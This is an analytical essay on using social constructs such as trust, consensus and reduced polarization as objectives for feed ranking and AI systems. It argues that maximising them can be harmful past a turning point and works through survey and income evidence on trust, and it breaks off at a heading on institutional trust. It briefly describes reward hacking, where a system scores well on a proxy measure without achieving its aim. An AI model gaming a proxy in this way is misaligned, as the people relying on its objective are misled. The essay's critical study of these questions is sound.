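# Social Constructs That Become Harmful in Excess: Trust, Consensus, Emotional Engagement and Reduced Polarization as AI Objectives

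## Social constructs as AI objectives and the assumption that more is better

In the social sciences, a construct is a social quality, such as trust, that researchers define and measure with a scale or a codebook (written rules for rating texts or behaviour). In AI, an objective is the quantity that designers build a system to raise, lower or hold steady. A group of computer scientists and social scientists has recently proposed using social constructs as AI objectives. A social media feed, for example, would rank posts by their likely effect on democratic attitudes as well as by the clicks they attract. The proposal responds to a well-founded complaint about feeds, but it assumes that more of the chosen construct is always better. There is reason to doubt this for trust, consensus, emotional engagement and reduced polarization. Each may help only up to a point, or only when it matches something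 else, so a system that maximizes it could do harm.

### How researchers measure a construct

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, as they can a price. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) classes it as a latent concept, which they have to infer from indirect signs. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers usually measure such concepts. They start with a broad idea that has many meanings, narrow it to an explicit definition, build an instrument that fits the definition, and apply the instrument to get numbers.

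The European Social Survey records trust as a number. Interviewers using its *ESS Round 10 Source Questionnaire* (2023) ask respondents to choose a score from 0 (one can't be too careful in dealing with people) to 10 ("most people can be trusted"). Breyer (2015), in *Social Trust Scale (ESS)*, documents a scale that combines this question with two others, on whether people are fair and whether they are helpful. Among some 54,000 respondents in 29 countries in 2012, the average answer to the trust question was 4.94. On the three questions combined, national averages ranged from 3.59 in Bulgaria to 6.83 in Denmark.

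The classic way to judge whether these numbers track trust is to check that they correlate with what theory links to trust and stay distinct from what theory separates from it. Dell and Rambachan trace this approach to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Breyer checked social trust in this way and found that it correlated at 0.44 with trust in political institutions, at 0.28 with happiness and at −0.16 with the importance people attach to security, all in the expected direction.

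Those checks support the claim that the question measures trust, but they do not show how much trust is good for anyone. A correlation coefficient of this kind summarises a relation as one straight line through everybody's answers, so it cannot show whether moving from 8 to 10 benefits a person as much as moving from 3 to 5, or at all.

### The four-step recipe

The case for turning such measures into objectives comes from Bernstein, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*. A feed typically works by prediction. Models estimate how likely a user is to reply to a post, share it or complain about it, and the platform combines the estimates, often as a weighted sum, into one score per post. Bernstein and colleagues argue that the values behind these scores are mostly individual ones, such as enjoyment and stimulation, and that the score contains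 nothing about effects on society. Social scientists, meanwhile, have spent decades making their constructs precise enough for different raters to agree. That precision, they argue, now suffices for a large language model to do the rating. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Identify a social science construct that measures the value in question.
2. Translate the construct into an automated model, for instance by rewriting a survey or codebook as a prompt for a language model.
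3. Test the model's ratings against those of human annotators.
4. Integrate the model into the ranking algorithm.

Their worked example is support for partisan violence, one of eight variables in a political science scale of anti-democratic attitudes. They turn the survey questions into a prompt that defines the variable and asks the model to rate a message from 1 to 3 according to whether it supports violence, calls the other party names, or uses emotion or exaggeration. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, applied this method to all eight variables and tested the resulting feeds in online experiments. Each post's eight ratings add up to a total between 8 and 24, and the posts with the highest totals go at the bottom of the feed. They used GPT-4, whose totals correlated at 0.75 with those of the human coders.

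The total is a proxy measure, a number that stands in for a construct inside a system. It differs from the political scientists' original scale, which measures people's attitudes, because Jia and colleagues rate posts by how much each would promote those attitudes in its audience.

Later systems covered more values. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) began with 145 values from six published frameworks and ended with a library of 78, which users of X (formerly Twitter) can turn up or down in their own feeds. *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), a Stanford HAI summary by several of the original proponents, asks whether similar strategies could help align AI systems with human values more broadly.

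### Where "more is better" enters

The wording of the trust question doesn't imply that 10 is the right answer. Someone who lives among swindlers may sensibly answer 3. The survey researcher's job is finished once people have placed themselves on the scale.

The ranking step also needs a preferred direction, because a feed has to put one post above another. Bernstein and colleagues write that "AI systems work to maximize some outcome", and maximising an outcome means favouring one end of a scale. An optimiser is any process, such as training or feed ranking, that picks whatever scores best on an objective.

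The system of Jia and colleagues treats less trust as worse. Social distrust is one of its eight anti-democratic attitudes, and the example questions include one on general trust almost identical to the European one, so a cautious answer counts as a sign of an anti-democratic attitude. In the prompt for social distrust, one of the two things that raise a post's rating is "any name-calling or terms that reduce trust". Suppose a post reports, accurately and in level language, that a mayor took bribes. If the prompt is read literally, the post gets a 2 instead of a 1 for social distrust. It also gets a 2 for opposition to bipartisanship, whose prompt contains the same clause, and for social distance, whose prompt counts terms that increase distrust. Its total rises from 8 to 11, and it drops below a post about the mayor's new park benches. A language model might read the instructions more charitably,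 but they don't distinguish distrust that is warranted by the facts from other distrust.

The arithmetic is plainest in Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system sorts posts by

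$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k \, v_{ik}$$

where $v_{ik}$ is the strength of value $k$ in post $i$ and $w_k$ is the user's weight. A post that scores 6 for caring gets 6 points from a user who set that weight to 1 and −6 from a user who set it to −1. The user thus chooses a direction and a strength. What the user cannot choose is a level. If only one value carries a positive weight, the 6s come before the 3s however small the weight is, and someone who wants a moderate dose of novelty has no setting for it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that linear weights miss preferences that depend on combinations of values. A preference for a middling amount of a single value escapes them too.

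Scoring posts one at a time adds to the difficulty, because the twentieth caring post in a feed earns as many points as the first, although "too much" is usually a property of the whole feed. Kolluri and colleagues kept a value for their library if it referred to the content of a post, if a rater could identify it from that post alone, and if its rating did not depend heavily on personal taste. They reasonably dropped "Diversity of Content" under the second test because no single post is diverse. None of the three tests covers whether more of the value is always better.

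Bernstein and colleagues warn that raising one value can undermine another, and cite Facebook's effort to promote exchanges between friends, which spread misinformation. They want platforms to monitor effects on users and society. They also ask under what conditions a feed might amplify speech that increases partisan animosity, which comes close to granting that less animosity is not always the goal. Still, they propose to resolve conflicts by weighing the values against each other, and a fixed weight on trust stays the same whether trust is low or already high.

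The harm done by assuming that more is better depends on where people start and how strongly the system influences them. If trust is at 3 and the best level is 6, a system that rewards trust moves people in the right direction until they reach 6. A feed that only reorders posts people might have seen anyway may never influence them much, so the assumption could be harmless there, but it could do great harm in a more influential system.

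### Three shapes

A construct can relate to an outcome in several ways. Suppose researchers score an outcome, such as how well a neighbourhood handles its common affairs, from 0 to 100 at three levels of trust.

A relation is monotonic if it always moves in one direction. Here, that means more of the construct never makes the outcome worse. For example, the outcome might be 40, 60 and 80 at trust levels of 2, 5 and 8.

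At saturation, more of the construct stops improving outcomes but does not yet harm them. For example, as the construct increases, outcomes might rise from 40 to 70 and then stay at 70.

In a non-monotonic relation, more of the construct helps over one range and harms over another. For example, the outcomes might be 40, 70 and 50 at low, medium and high levels of the construct.

The turning point is the level at which the effect changes sign, and a curve that rises to a peak and then falls is an inverted U. A saturating relation is still monotonic, since the outcome never gets worse. A system that maximises the construct past saturation wastes effort and may sacrifice other benefits, but it does not damage the outcome. Maximising the construct past a turning point does damage the outcome, and a system that is better at maximising it does more damage.

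### Two curves that are easily confused

When an objective built on a construct goes wrong, people usually blame the measure. Bernstein and colleagues point to the gap between a value and its "operational surrogate", which leaves room for reward hacking, where a system scores well on the measure without delivering what it stands for. Their own prompt for partisan violence has such a gap. A message gets a 3 if it supports violence and also contains both name-calling and emotion or exaggeration. It gets a 2 if it does not support violence but contains either of the other two, and a 1 if it contains none of the three. A message that calmly endorses violence without insults fits none of these rules.

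That fault lies in the curve that relates the proxy measure to the construct. A second curve relates the construct to what people value. Let $c$ be the true level of the construct, $p = g(c)$ the proxy measure and $v = f(c)$ the outcome people care about. As the optimiser raises $p$, $v$ keeps rising only if $g$ is sound and $f$ is monotonically increasing. Evidence for one of these conditions is not evidence for the other.

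In an invented example, trust $c$ runs from 0 to 10 and the outcome for people is $f(c) = c(12 - c)$. The outcome is 27 when trust is 3, peaks at 36 when trust is 6 and falls to 20 when trust is 10. A system that maximizes a perfect measure of trust, $p = c$, would raise trust from 3 to 10 and leave people worse off than when it started. If the measure is faulty and gives the same reading for every level from 7 up, the system gains nothing by raising trust past 7. If it stops there, the outcome is 35, and repairing the measure would make the outcome worse.

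The harm from too much trust, consensus, emotional engagement or reduced polarization comes from the second curve, which work on measurement mostly doesn't address. Jia and colleagues ran their first study with expert ratings in place of a language model, to learn what a hypothetical "perfect" AI would achieve. That removes the language model's errors but doesn't show how far anyone should lower distrust. Dell and Rambachan separate defining a construct well from observing it accurately, and a team could do both to the highest standard without learning anything about $f$. In *Culture in the Code*, an anthropological critique of AI alignment, Schmer-Galunder (2026) lists among the field's rarely examined assumptions that values become appropriate targets for optimisation once they are defined precisely enough. She is right that precision is not enough for constructs with a turning point, but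 designers needn't leave these constructs out of objectives, since an objective can also be a cap, a target, a band or a constraint.

One could argue that the second curve has a turning point only because trust is loosely defined, and that a proper definition would count too much trust as gullibility. This is a reasonable argument in what Wallach and colleagues call a conceptual debate, which is about whether a definition reflects what its users want from it. But the new definition also depends on how far other people deserve trust, which the 0-to-10 question does not measure. Designers who adopt it need another instrument, and an objective that rewards a match between how much people trust others and how far those others deserve it.

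### The four constructs

Trust is the expectation that one can rely on the word or performance of a person or an AI system, and its value depends on whether that person or system deserves it. Consensus is the extent to which the members of a group hold the same view. It lets them act together, but they may lose the objection that would have caught a mistake. Emotional engagement is how deeply a person's feelings are involved in dealings with an AI system, such as a companion chatbot. Some warmth may be comforting, but a great deal may turn into dependence. Reduced polarization can mean a smaller distance between the policy positions of parties or citizens, or less dislike and distrust of people on the other political side. If a country's parties all held exactly the same positions, voters would have no choice between policies.

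## Why a good thing turns harmful past some level

Psychologists and management researchers have collected many cases in which too much of a good quality made things worse. Grant and Schwartz (2011) argued in *Too Much Of A Good Thing* that inverted-U effects are common in psychology, and that researchers overlook them because they focus on the benefits of positive traits, states and experiences. They took the idea from Aristotle, who held that people should cultivate each virtue at a mean between deficiency and excess.

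*The Too-Much-of-a-Good-Thing Effect in Management* (Pierce and Aguinis, 2013) gathers similar findings from eight areas of management research. Among new businesses, for example, sales and employment rose with the founders' hours of guided preparation, but only up to a point between 136 and 143 hours. In three analyses of publicly traded US companies, performance improved with the rate of growth, then dropped steeply among the fastest growers. Both findings come from comparing firms that probably differed in other ways, so they don't prove that a particular founder would have sold more by stopping at 140 hours.

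A construct can become harmful in excess for at least four reasons. Its benefits may flatten while its harms keep growing, it may overshoot something it ought to match, or it may crowd out another good. The scale used to measure it may also combine a helpful kind with a harmful kind. All four can produce an inverted U, but designers who want to avoid the harm need to know which one applies because the four call for different objectives.

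### Costs that outgrow benefits

The first hour of planning may expose a fatal flaw in a business idea, but the two-hundredth takes just as long and may only settle the colour of the brochure.

Suppose a construct has a level $x$ on a scale from 0 to 16. Its benefit is $12\sqrt{x}$, which rises quickly at first and then more slowly, and its cost is $2x$, which rises at a constant rate. The value that remains is

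$$v(x) = 12\sqrt{x} - 2x$$

| Level $x$ | Benefit | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 9 | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| 16 | 48 | 32 | 16 |

The benefit keeps rising past 9, but by a little less with each step. The step from 8 to 9 adds about 2.06 in benefit and 2 in harm. The step from 9 to 10 adds about 1.95 in benefit and the same 2 in harm, and every step after that also adds more harm than benefit.

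The turning point depends heavily on the cost. With a cost of $cx$, value peaks at $x = 36/c^2$, so halving the cost quadruples the best level. If the cost is $3x$, the peak moves down to $x = 4$, and at level 16, the top of the scale, the benefit and the cost are both 48. If the cost is $x$, the peak moves up to $x = 36$, far beyond the end of the scale. Value then rises throughout the scale, from 11 at level 1 to 32 at level 16, so the relation looks monotonic.

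With the original cost of $2x$, researchers could also reach opposite conclusions about the same curve, depending on the people they studied. Those who studied people between levels 1 and 4 would find that the construct helps. A study of people at levels 4 and 16 would find no difference, and one that covered only levels 9 to 16 would find that the construct harms. Pierce and Aguinis think this explains many contradictory results in management research, where different studies of the same quality find positive, negative or no effects.

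When this is the cause, an objective needs a level at which to stop, and the right level in one setting may be wrong in another. A designer who learned that level 9 is best where the cost is $2x$, and used it where the cost is $3x$, would get a value of 9. Level 4 would give 12, the highest value available in that setting.

### A mismatch with a referent

For some constructs, the right level depends on a second quantity, the referent, which the construct ought to match. The referent of trust is trustworthiness, so trusting an honest bank helps, while trusting a swindler just as much is ruinous. A mismatch in either direction does harm, because people who trust too little turn down good offers and people who trust too much accept bad ones.

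Such a relation can easily be mistaken for an ordinary inverted U. Suppose three people each deal with a different seller, and the sellers' trustworthiness is 2, 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale. Each person loses one point for every point of difference between their trust and their seller's trustworthiness. If all three trust at level 2, they lose 0, 3 and 6 points, or 9 in total. They also lose 9 if they all trust at level 8, but only 6 if they all trust at level 5. A researcher who plotted their combined result against the level of trust would find a peak in the middle and might recommend moderate trust to everyone, although it suits only one of the three. If each person's trust matched their own seller's trustworthiness, they would lose nothing.

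An objective for a construct of this kind should therefore reward a match between the construct and its referent, such as between people's trust in a system and the system's reliability. Measuring both takes more work than finding a single target level, but designers gain a second way to close the gap, because they can sometimes change the referent. If the system is their own, they can make it more reliable instead of changing how much people trust it. Economists have applied similar reasoning to trust and income, as the next section explains.

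### Crowding out another good

Too much of a good quality can also do harm outside the area where people expect it to help. In *Bored by Interest*, Shin and Grant (2019) studied intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable. They asked 105 salespeople at a department store in Seoul how interesting they found each of their six main tasks, such as selling, managing the inventory and handling returns. Supervisors rated how well each person did each task. Salespeople who found one task extremely interesting did worse on their other tasks than those whose favourite was only moderately interesting. So did those who found none of their tasks very interesting.

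A survey in a single store can't rule out other explanations, so Shin and Grant followed it with a laboratory experiment in the United States. They varied how interesting participants' first task was, then gave them a second task. People who had started with a highly interesting task did worse on the second if it was dull, but not if it was interesting too. Boredom explained the effect, while fatigue and lingering thoughts about the first task did not.

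Shin and Grant cite much earlier research in which intrinsic motivation improved people's performance on the task they enjoyed. Someone who measured only how well people did their favourite task could conclude that more motivation is always better, and would not see that the returns desk was being neglected.

A good thing can crowd out others when they compete for a scarce resource, such as time. Frederick Oswald, a psychologist at Rice University, led experiments in the US Navy in which people handled several tasks on a computer monitor. According to Rice Business' *Too Much Of A Good Thing*, exceptional conscientiousness made little difference at normal speed but lowered performance when the tasks sped up in an "emergency", apparently because attention to detail on one task took time from the others.

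In economic terms, the lost good is another cost, so crowding out can be treated as a special case of costs outgrowing benefits. The remedies differ, though, because a designer can protect the other good directly. Suppose a feed has 20 places, and each friendly post takes a place that could have gone to local news. The designer could reserve three places for local news and let friendly posts compete for the rest, without deciding how much friendliness is best. Or the designer could weigh the two goods against each other, as Bernstein and colleagues propose for conflicts between values. Either way, the objective has to include a trade-off, and the system has to measure both goods.

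### Two kinds on one scale

A scale may also combine two things with opposite effects. Conscientiousness is the tendency to be careful, organised, hardworking and persistent. Pierce and Aguinis note that extremely high conscientiousness may reflect a psychological disorder, in which case it may be a different construct.

Suppose a questionnaire adds two scores, each from 0 to 8, one for diligence and one for compulsive checking. Each point of diligence improves a person's work by one point, and each point of compulsive checking worsens it by one. Suppose also that only people with full marks for diligence score above 0 on compulsive checking. Totals of 4, 8, 12 and 16 then correspond to net improvements of 4, 8, 4 and 0 points. The result is an inverted U that peaks at a total of 8, even though more diligence always improves the work.

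Designers need a better-defined construct, with a separate score for each kind, so that they can raise one and lower the other. Holding the total at 8 would work poorly, because a person with 4 points of each kind also has a total of 8, and that combination has a value of 0. Measuring the total more accurately would not fix this. Polarization may also need separate scores, since the word covers both disagreement about policy and dislike of opponents.

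### One curve, four explanations

The best-known inverted U in this literature is between conscientiousness and job performance. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Le, Oh and colleagues (2011) studied two samples and found that conscientiousness and emotional stability both had curved relations with job performance. According to Pierce and Aguinis, the curves for conscientiousness peaked at a lower level in simple jobs than in complex ones. Any of the four causes could explain a curve like this.

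| Cause | Why very conscientious people might do worse | What would support this explanation | What an objective would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs outgrow benefits | Each further check takes as long as the last but catches fewer errors | The best level rises when checking becomes quicker | A level |
| Mismatch with a referent | They take more care than the job requires | The best level follows the amount of care each job requires | A match |
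| Crowding out | Attention to one task leaves too little for the others | Work on that task stays good while the other work suffers | A trade-off |
| Mixture of two kinds | The highest scores include compulsive checking | Diligence on its own never lowers performance | A better-defined construct |

A mismatch could explain the difference between simple and complex jobs, but the first explanation fits equally well, because a simple job leaves fewer errors for extra care to prevent. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to change how much time or effort care takes while keeping the job the same.

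Published studies often don't explain why a good thing turns harmful past some level. Haans, Pieters and He (2016), in *Thinking about U*, reviewed 110 articles on U-shaped and inverted-U relations in a leading business strategy journal. One common fault they list is too little argument about what causes the curve. *A multilevel review of curvilinear effects on the creative work of teams*, which covers 120 studies, found that researchers pay more attention to why the curves rise than to why they fall. The fall matters more to a designer, and a study that reports a turning point without a cause gives little guidance on what to do about it.

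### Does every good thing eventually turn?

Grant and Schwartz claim that inverted-U effects are common. Pierce and Aguinis go further and propose that "all seemingly monotonic positive relations" reach what they call an inflection point, after which the relation levels off and often becomes negative. If they are right, designers should never let a system maximise any construct.

Weighing benefits against harms does not support such a general claim. Without any harm, the value in the earlier example would be $12\sqrt{x}$, which keeps rising without limit, though more and more slowly. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not produce a turning point. More of the construct must also do some harm, and whether it does is an empirical question for each construct.

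The claim is also hard to refute. When the cost was $x$, value rose over the whole scale from 0 to 16, and the turning point lay at 36. Any relation that only rises in the data may be like this one, and data from inside the scale can't rule out a turn outside it. Pierce and Aguinis say that the location of each turning point depends on context, and they count levelling off as well as decline as support for the claim. They also suspect that many researchers tested for curves but didn't report the results because they weren't statistically significant. They may well be right, since curves are hard to detect in small samples, but then a failure to find a turning point hardly counts against the claim.

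Pierce and Aguinis make some testable predictions. They say most of the turning points they reviewed lie within the range researchers can observe. They also use a distinction from Aristotle to predict that the benefits of things good in themselves, such as general mental ability and wisdom, should level off, while actions and passions should become harmful in excess. They count conscientiousness among the passions.

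Mental ability has not followed the predicted pattern. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain to compare ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life. Higher ability was associated with better results on most outcomes, and they found no level at which it became harmful or stopped helping. Allowing for curved relationships explained only about an additional 0.1% of the variation between people.

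The case that too much conscientiousness is harmful has weakened too. *A large sample investigation of the presence of nonlinear personality-job performance relationships* (2018) found minimal evidence of curved relationships between personality and job performance in 123 data sets, all from the same personality questionnaire. Any decline among the highest scorers was very small on average, and job complexity did not affect the shape of the relationship, contrary to what Le and colleagues had found. Nickel, Roberts and Chernyshenko (2019), in *No Evidence of a Curvilinear Relation Between Conscientiousness and Relationship, Work*, found no curve for relationships or health either.

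A third test concerns self-control. Grant and Schwartz had suggested that people with a great deal of it might regulate themselves into a rigid and bland life. In *Too much of a good thing?*, Wiese, Tay and colleagues (2017) looked for a decline in happiness at high levels of self-control. Their six studies covered 5,318 people and used questionnaires, teachers' ratings, a behavioural task and reports of people's feelings during the day. None of the twelve tests for a curve found one in the first study, of 1,539 American schoolchildren, and two of twelve did in the second, of 667 schoolchildren. Over all six studies, more self-control went with greater happiness, with little sign of a downturn.

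Wiese and colleagues suggest that people may use self-control only when it benefits them, which would explain why having more of it might never become harmful. The same may be true of intelligence. Someone with great self-control can still eat the cake, and an ability that one can leave unused does little harm. Trust is different because a person who trusts a swindler is already exposed to fraud. These null results are therefore weaker evidence about trust than about other abilities.

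So the universal claim fails for some qualities within the range people ordinarily have, and nobody has tested it beyond that range. Scientists can reasonably ignore a turning point that no one reaches, but designers have less reason to, because an optimiser may push a construct further than people have taken it on their own. If the harm at level $x$ is $x$, value rises throughout the observed range and reaches 32 at level 16. If the scale could be extended and a system raised the level to 100, value would fall to 20.

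## Trust between people

Trust is more likely to have a turning point than intelligence or self-control. In *The Right Amount of Trust*, Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2009) looked for one in people's incomes. They built a simple model in which both too little and too much trust cost people money, then tested it on survey answers and incomes from 32 countries, mostly in Europe.

### A model of the right amount of trust

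An investor can put money into a venture with a stranger. An honest partner pays the promised return, while a dishonest one keeps it. The investor's trust is her belief that a share $\tau$ of partners is honest. The true share is $\pi$.

Suppose she starts with 4, and partners promise $4\sqrt{S}$ for an investment of $S$. She expects to end up with

$$4 - S + \tau \cdot 4\sqrt{S}$$

Investing slightly more costs her 1 per unit, and she expects it to return $2\tau/\sqrt{S}$ per unit. She stops when the two are equal, at $\sqrt{S} = 2\tau$, so she invests $S = 4\tau^2$. She invests nothing if she trusts nobody and all 4 if she trusts everybody.

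Her belief decides how much she invests, but the true share of honest partners decides what she gets back. Her average income is therefore

$$4 - S + \pi \cdot 4\sqrt{S} = 4 - 4\tau^2 + 8\pi\tau = 4 + 4\pi^2 - 4(\tau - \pi)^2$$

The last term is the price of being wrong. It is zero when $\tau = \pi$ and grows with the square of the error in either direction. If six partners in ten are honest, three investors with different beliefs would fare as follows:

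| Belief $\tau$ | Investment | Income with an honest partner | Income with a dishonest partner | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 5.44 | 3.84 | 4.80 |
| 0.6 | 1.44 | 7.36 | 2.56 | 5.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4.80 |

The suspicious investor and the fully trusting one both earn 0.64 less than the accurate one. The suspicious investor never loses much but misses good deals. The trusting one doubles her money six times in ten and loses everything the other four.

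The square root simplifies the arithmetic, but the result holds for any return $f(S)$ that rises by less and less as the investment grows. The investor stops where $\tau f'(S) = 1$. At that point, investing slightly more changes her true average income at a rate of $\pi f'(S) - 1$, which equals $\pi/\tau - 1$. This is positive when $\tau$ is below $\pi$ and negative when $\tau$ is above it, so income again peaks at $\tau = \pi$.

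If everyone's beliefs are accurate but the share of honest partners varies from person to person, the error term disappears and average income is $4 + 4\pi^2$. That is 4.16 where two partners in ten are honest, 5.44 where six are, and 8 where all are. A researcher who surveyed these people would correctly find that income rises with trust across the whole range. But if a designer used this finding as a reason to raise people's trust, and their partners did not also become more honest, everyone would become poorer except those who already trusted fully.

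### Income and trust in Europe

Butler and colleagues used answers to the European Social Survey's 0-to-10 trust question and data on household income after tax, from five rounds of interviews between 2002 and 2010. Their baseline analysis of 102,298 observations compares people within the same country and adjusts for age, education, employment, marriage, attitudes to risk and other characteristics. It produces a separate estimate for each of the eleven possible answers, so the relationship between trust and income can take any shape.

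People who answered 7 had the highest income. Those who answered 1 earned 14% less, about the same as the income difference associated with a college degree, and those who answered 10 earned 7.3% less.

Butler and colleagues also ran the analysis separately for eight countries with low average trust, including Bulgaria, Greece and Turkey, and on 38,991 answers to a Swedish survey. The table shows how much income differs from that of people who answered 0, in hundredths of a log point. Small differences in this unit are close to percentages.

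| Answer | All countries | Low-trust countries | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| 7 | 14.0 | 12.9 | 29.5 |
| 8 | 13.9 | 9.9 | 31.9 |
| 9 | 13.8 | 5.1 | 33.7 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 26.0 |

In the full sample, income is flat across trust scores from 7 to 9 and then drops sharply. Nearly all of the drop comes from people who answered 10, who are only 2.1% of respondents. Without them, the curve would level off and show no harm from high trust.

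People who choose the very top of a scale may be unusual in other ways. Butler and colleagues compared them with people at their country's median level of trust and found that they were almost six years older on average and more often women, but similar in education and attitudes to risk. When the researchers also controlled for trust in the legal system, people who answered 10 to that question earned about 9% less than those who answered 9. Complete trust may reduce income in both cases, or people who readily give the top answer may earn less for reasons unrelated to trust. The drop for trust in other people remained after this adjustment, at about half the income advantage of those who answered 9, but that doesn't settle which explanation is right.

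Swedish data help with part of this problem. In Sweden, 6.9% of respondents answered 10, too many to dismiss as a few unusual people, and the same drop in income appears among men and women, young and old, and entrepreneurs and employees. But Swedish incomes rise up to 9 and fall only at 10, so the Swedish curve has the same weakness as the European one.

The evidence of harm is better in low-trust countries, because income there starts falling at a trust level of 8. The estimates are less precise (the standard errors at 9 and 10 are nearly 4 points), but the pattern fits the model. Income peaks at 7 in low-trust countries, at 8 in those with average trust and at 9 in high-trust ones. If people in high-trust countries are more trustworthy, as Butler and colleagues assume, then the best level of trust rises with people's trustworthiness. The claim that too much trust does more harm than good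 would not by itself predict this.

### Does trust cause the difference in income?

Prosperity may make people more trusting, which could explain why income rises with trust at low levels but not why it falls at the highest levels. If prosperity instead made people less trusting, that could explain the fall but not the rise. Butler and colleagues also considered whether richer people can afford better information about others. Their answers would then cluster near how trustworthy others really are, while poorer people's answers would be scattered at both ends. But the researchers didn't find that answers varied less among the rich. They did find that incomes vary more among trusting people, as in the example, where the gap between a good and a bad outcome is 1.6 for the suspicious investor and 8 for the fully trusting one.

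To address reverse causation directly, Butler and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a stand-in for trust that should affect income only through trust. People inherit some of their trust from their parents, and a boom in Spain can hardly affect the trust that the children of Spanish emigrants inherited. The researchers therefore replaced the trust level of a Spaniard at the 10th percentile in Spain, for example, with the 10th percentile among children of Spanish emigrants elsewhere in the survey. In a fitted quadratic curve, income peaked at a trust level of 8.5 with the stand-in and 8.66 without it.

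This check is weaker than it looks because a person's own answer determines which percentile the researchers look up. If a pay rise made a Spaniard more trusting, the stand-in would rise too. The quadratic curves are also nearly flat at the top. By their coefficients, someone who answers 10 earns only about 0.4% less than someone at the peak, though a quadratic curve can't reproduce a sudden drop at one answer.

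Laboratory evidence avoids the problem. An early version of the paper reports a trust game in which players decide how much money to hand to a randomly chosen partner, who may return some of it. Players' earnings in the game can't have caused the beliefs they brought to it, and everyone draws partners from the same pool. Earnings in the game also rose with trust up to a point and then fell.

Butler and colleagues also looked for the losses directly. One round of the European Social Survey asked people how often in the past five years a bank had failed to offer them the best deal, a tradesman had overcharged them, or someone had sold them faulty second-hand goods or food packed to hide the worse bits. Trusting people reported fewer such incidents. This seems to contradict the model, but being cheated may make people stop trusting, and suspicious people may notice more cheating or count every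 disappointment as fraud.

A second instrumental variable, the freedom that managers give people at work, reverses the result. Butler and colleagues reasoned that managers delegate more to trustworthy employees, and that trustworthy people tend to assume others are like themselves. On this estimate, each additional point of trust adds 2.1 to a person's total score for incidents. The direction makes sense, but the size is hard to believe, because a typical difference in trust between two people, about 2.5 points, would add more than 5 to a total that averages only about 2.5. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that people with more freedom at work may also differ in skill. Skilled people may be better at recognising a bad deal.

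### Most people trust too little

The investor's best level of trust depends on her partners, so Butler and colleagues also estimated a version that allows people to face more or less trustworthy partners. Its main equation has the same form as the worked example, with a maximum income minus a penalty for the squared gap between trust and trustworthiness. In a country where average trust is 5, the level that maximises income comes out at 6.6, or 7.1 with additional adjustments. More generally, for a typical person in a country with average trust $x$, the best level is

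$$\tau^* = 2.6 + 0.8x$$

which lies above the average everywhere on the scale. The abstract of the journal version of *The Right Amount of Trust* (2016) keeps the hump but leaves this finding out.

Most people lose little income by trusting others too much or too little. About half of respondents lose less than 1.6% of their potential income, and three quarters lose less than 6.4%, but a tenth lose more than 13%. Very distrustful people who live among fairly trustworthy ones typically make the largest errors. A system that raised trust would therefore do good at first in most places, which is the best argument for treating trust as something to increase.

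However, the best level varies greatly with average trust. By the same formula, it is 5 where average trust is 3 and 8.2 where average trust is 7. If a designer used the 8.2 target in the less trusting country, people who reached it would lose about 5% of their income.

The formula also lacks a direct measure of trustworthiness. Butler and colleagues use a country's average trust to stand in for it, and infer the rest from where income peaks. This is reasonable when nobody is trying to change the average. But suppose a platform sets its target by the formula, raises everyone's trust from 5 to 6.6, and recalculates after the next survey. The new target is 7.9. If the platform keeps raising trust to each new target and recalculating, the targets rise to 8.9, then 9.7, and then past the end of the scale, even though nobody has become more honest. A system meant to match trust to trustworthiness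 needs a measure of trustworthiness that it can't change by raising trust.

### Why trusting countries are richer

Countries where people trust each other more tend to be richer, with no sign of a peak. The model can produce this pattern when people's beliefs roughly track the honesty of those around them. Countries then fall along the rising curve $4 + 4\pi^2$, even though each individual's income within a country rises and then falls as their trust increases.

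Butler and colleagues' second reason is that money lost to a cheat still exists, whereas distrust prevents some ventures from happening, so nobody gets the money. If dishonest partners keep the full return in the example with six honest partners in ten, they take an average of 0.64 from each suspicious investor, 1.92 from each accurate one and 3.20 from each fully trusting one. Adding the investors' own incomes gives totals of 5.44, 7.36 and 8. The total keeps rising up to full trust, although the investors do best at 0.6.

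A system designed to maximise national income could therefore raise it by making people gullible. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether the designers care who ends up with the money. The calculation also assumes that the share of honest partners stays fixed. If easy victims attract more swindlers, total income may fall.

### Teams that stop checking

Too much trust can do harm even when nobody is dishonest. The management researcher Claus Langfred (2004) studied self-managing teams, which have no supervisor to check their work. He had students fill out questionnaires after four months about how they felt about each other, according to a Washington University in St. Louis news article on the study. Members of high-trust teams did little monitoring of one another's work, and those teams performed worse when members also had a lot of individual autonomy. Langfred concluded that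 "all teams need at least some level of monitoring".

Suppose a project has five parts, each with a 5% chance of containing a serious mistake. If nobody checks, the chance that the whole project is sound is about 77%. If members check each other's parts and catch four mistakes in five, it rises to about 95%. The members need these checks even if they are all honest and capable and deserve each other's trust.

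Here trust does harm by reducing checking, which is also valuable. A designer of software for such teams could have a second person review each part, without trying to change how much members trust each other. Langfred observed students' trust rather than assigning it, so his study can't show that making a team more trusting would make it check less. But requiring a review takes little effort, so it is a reasonable precaution even if high trust only sometimes leads to less checking.

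### Trust in institutions

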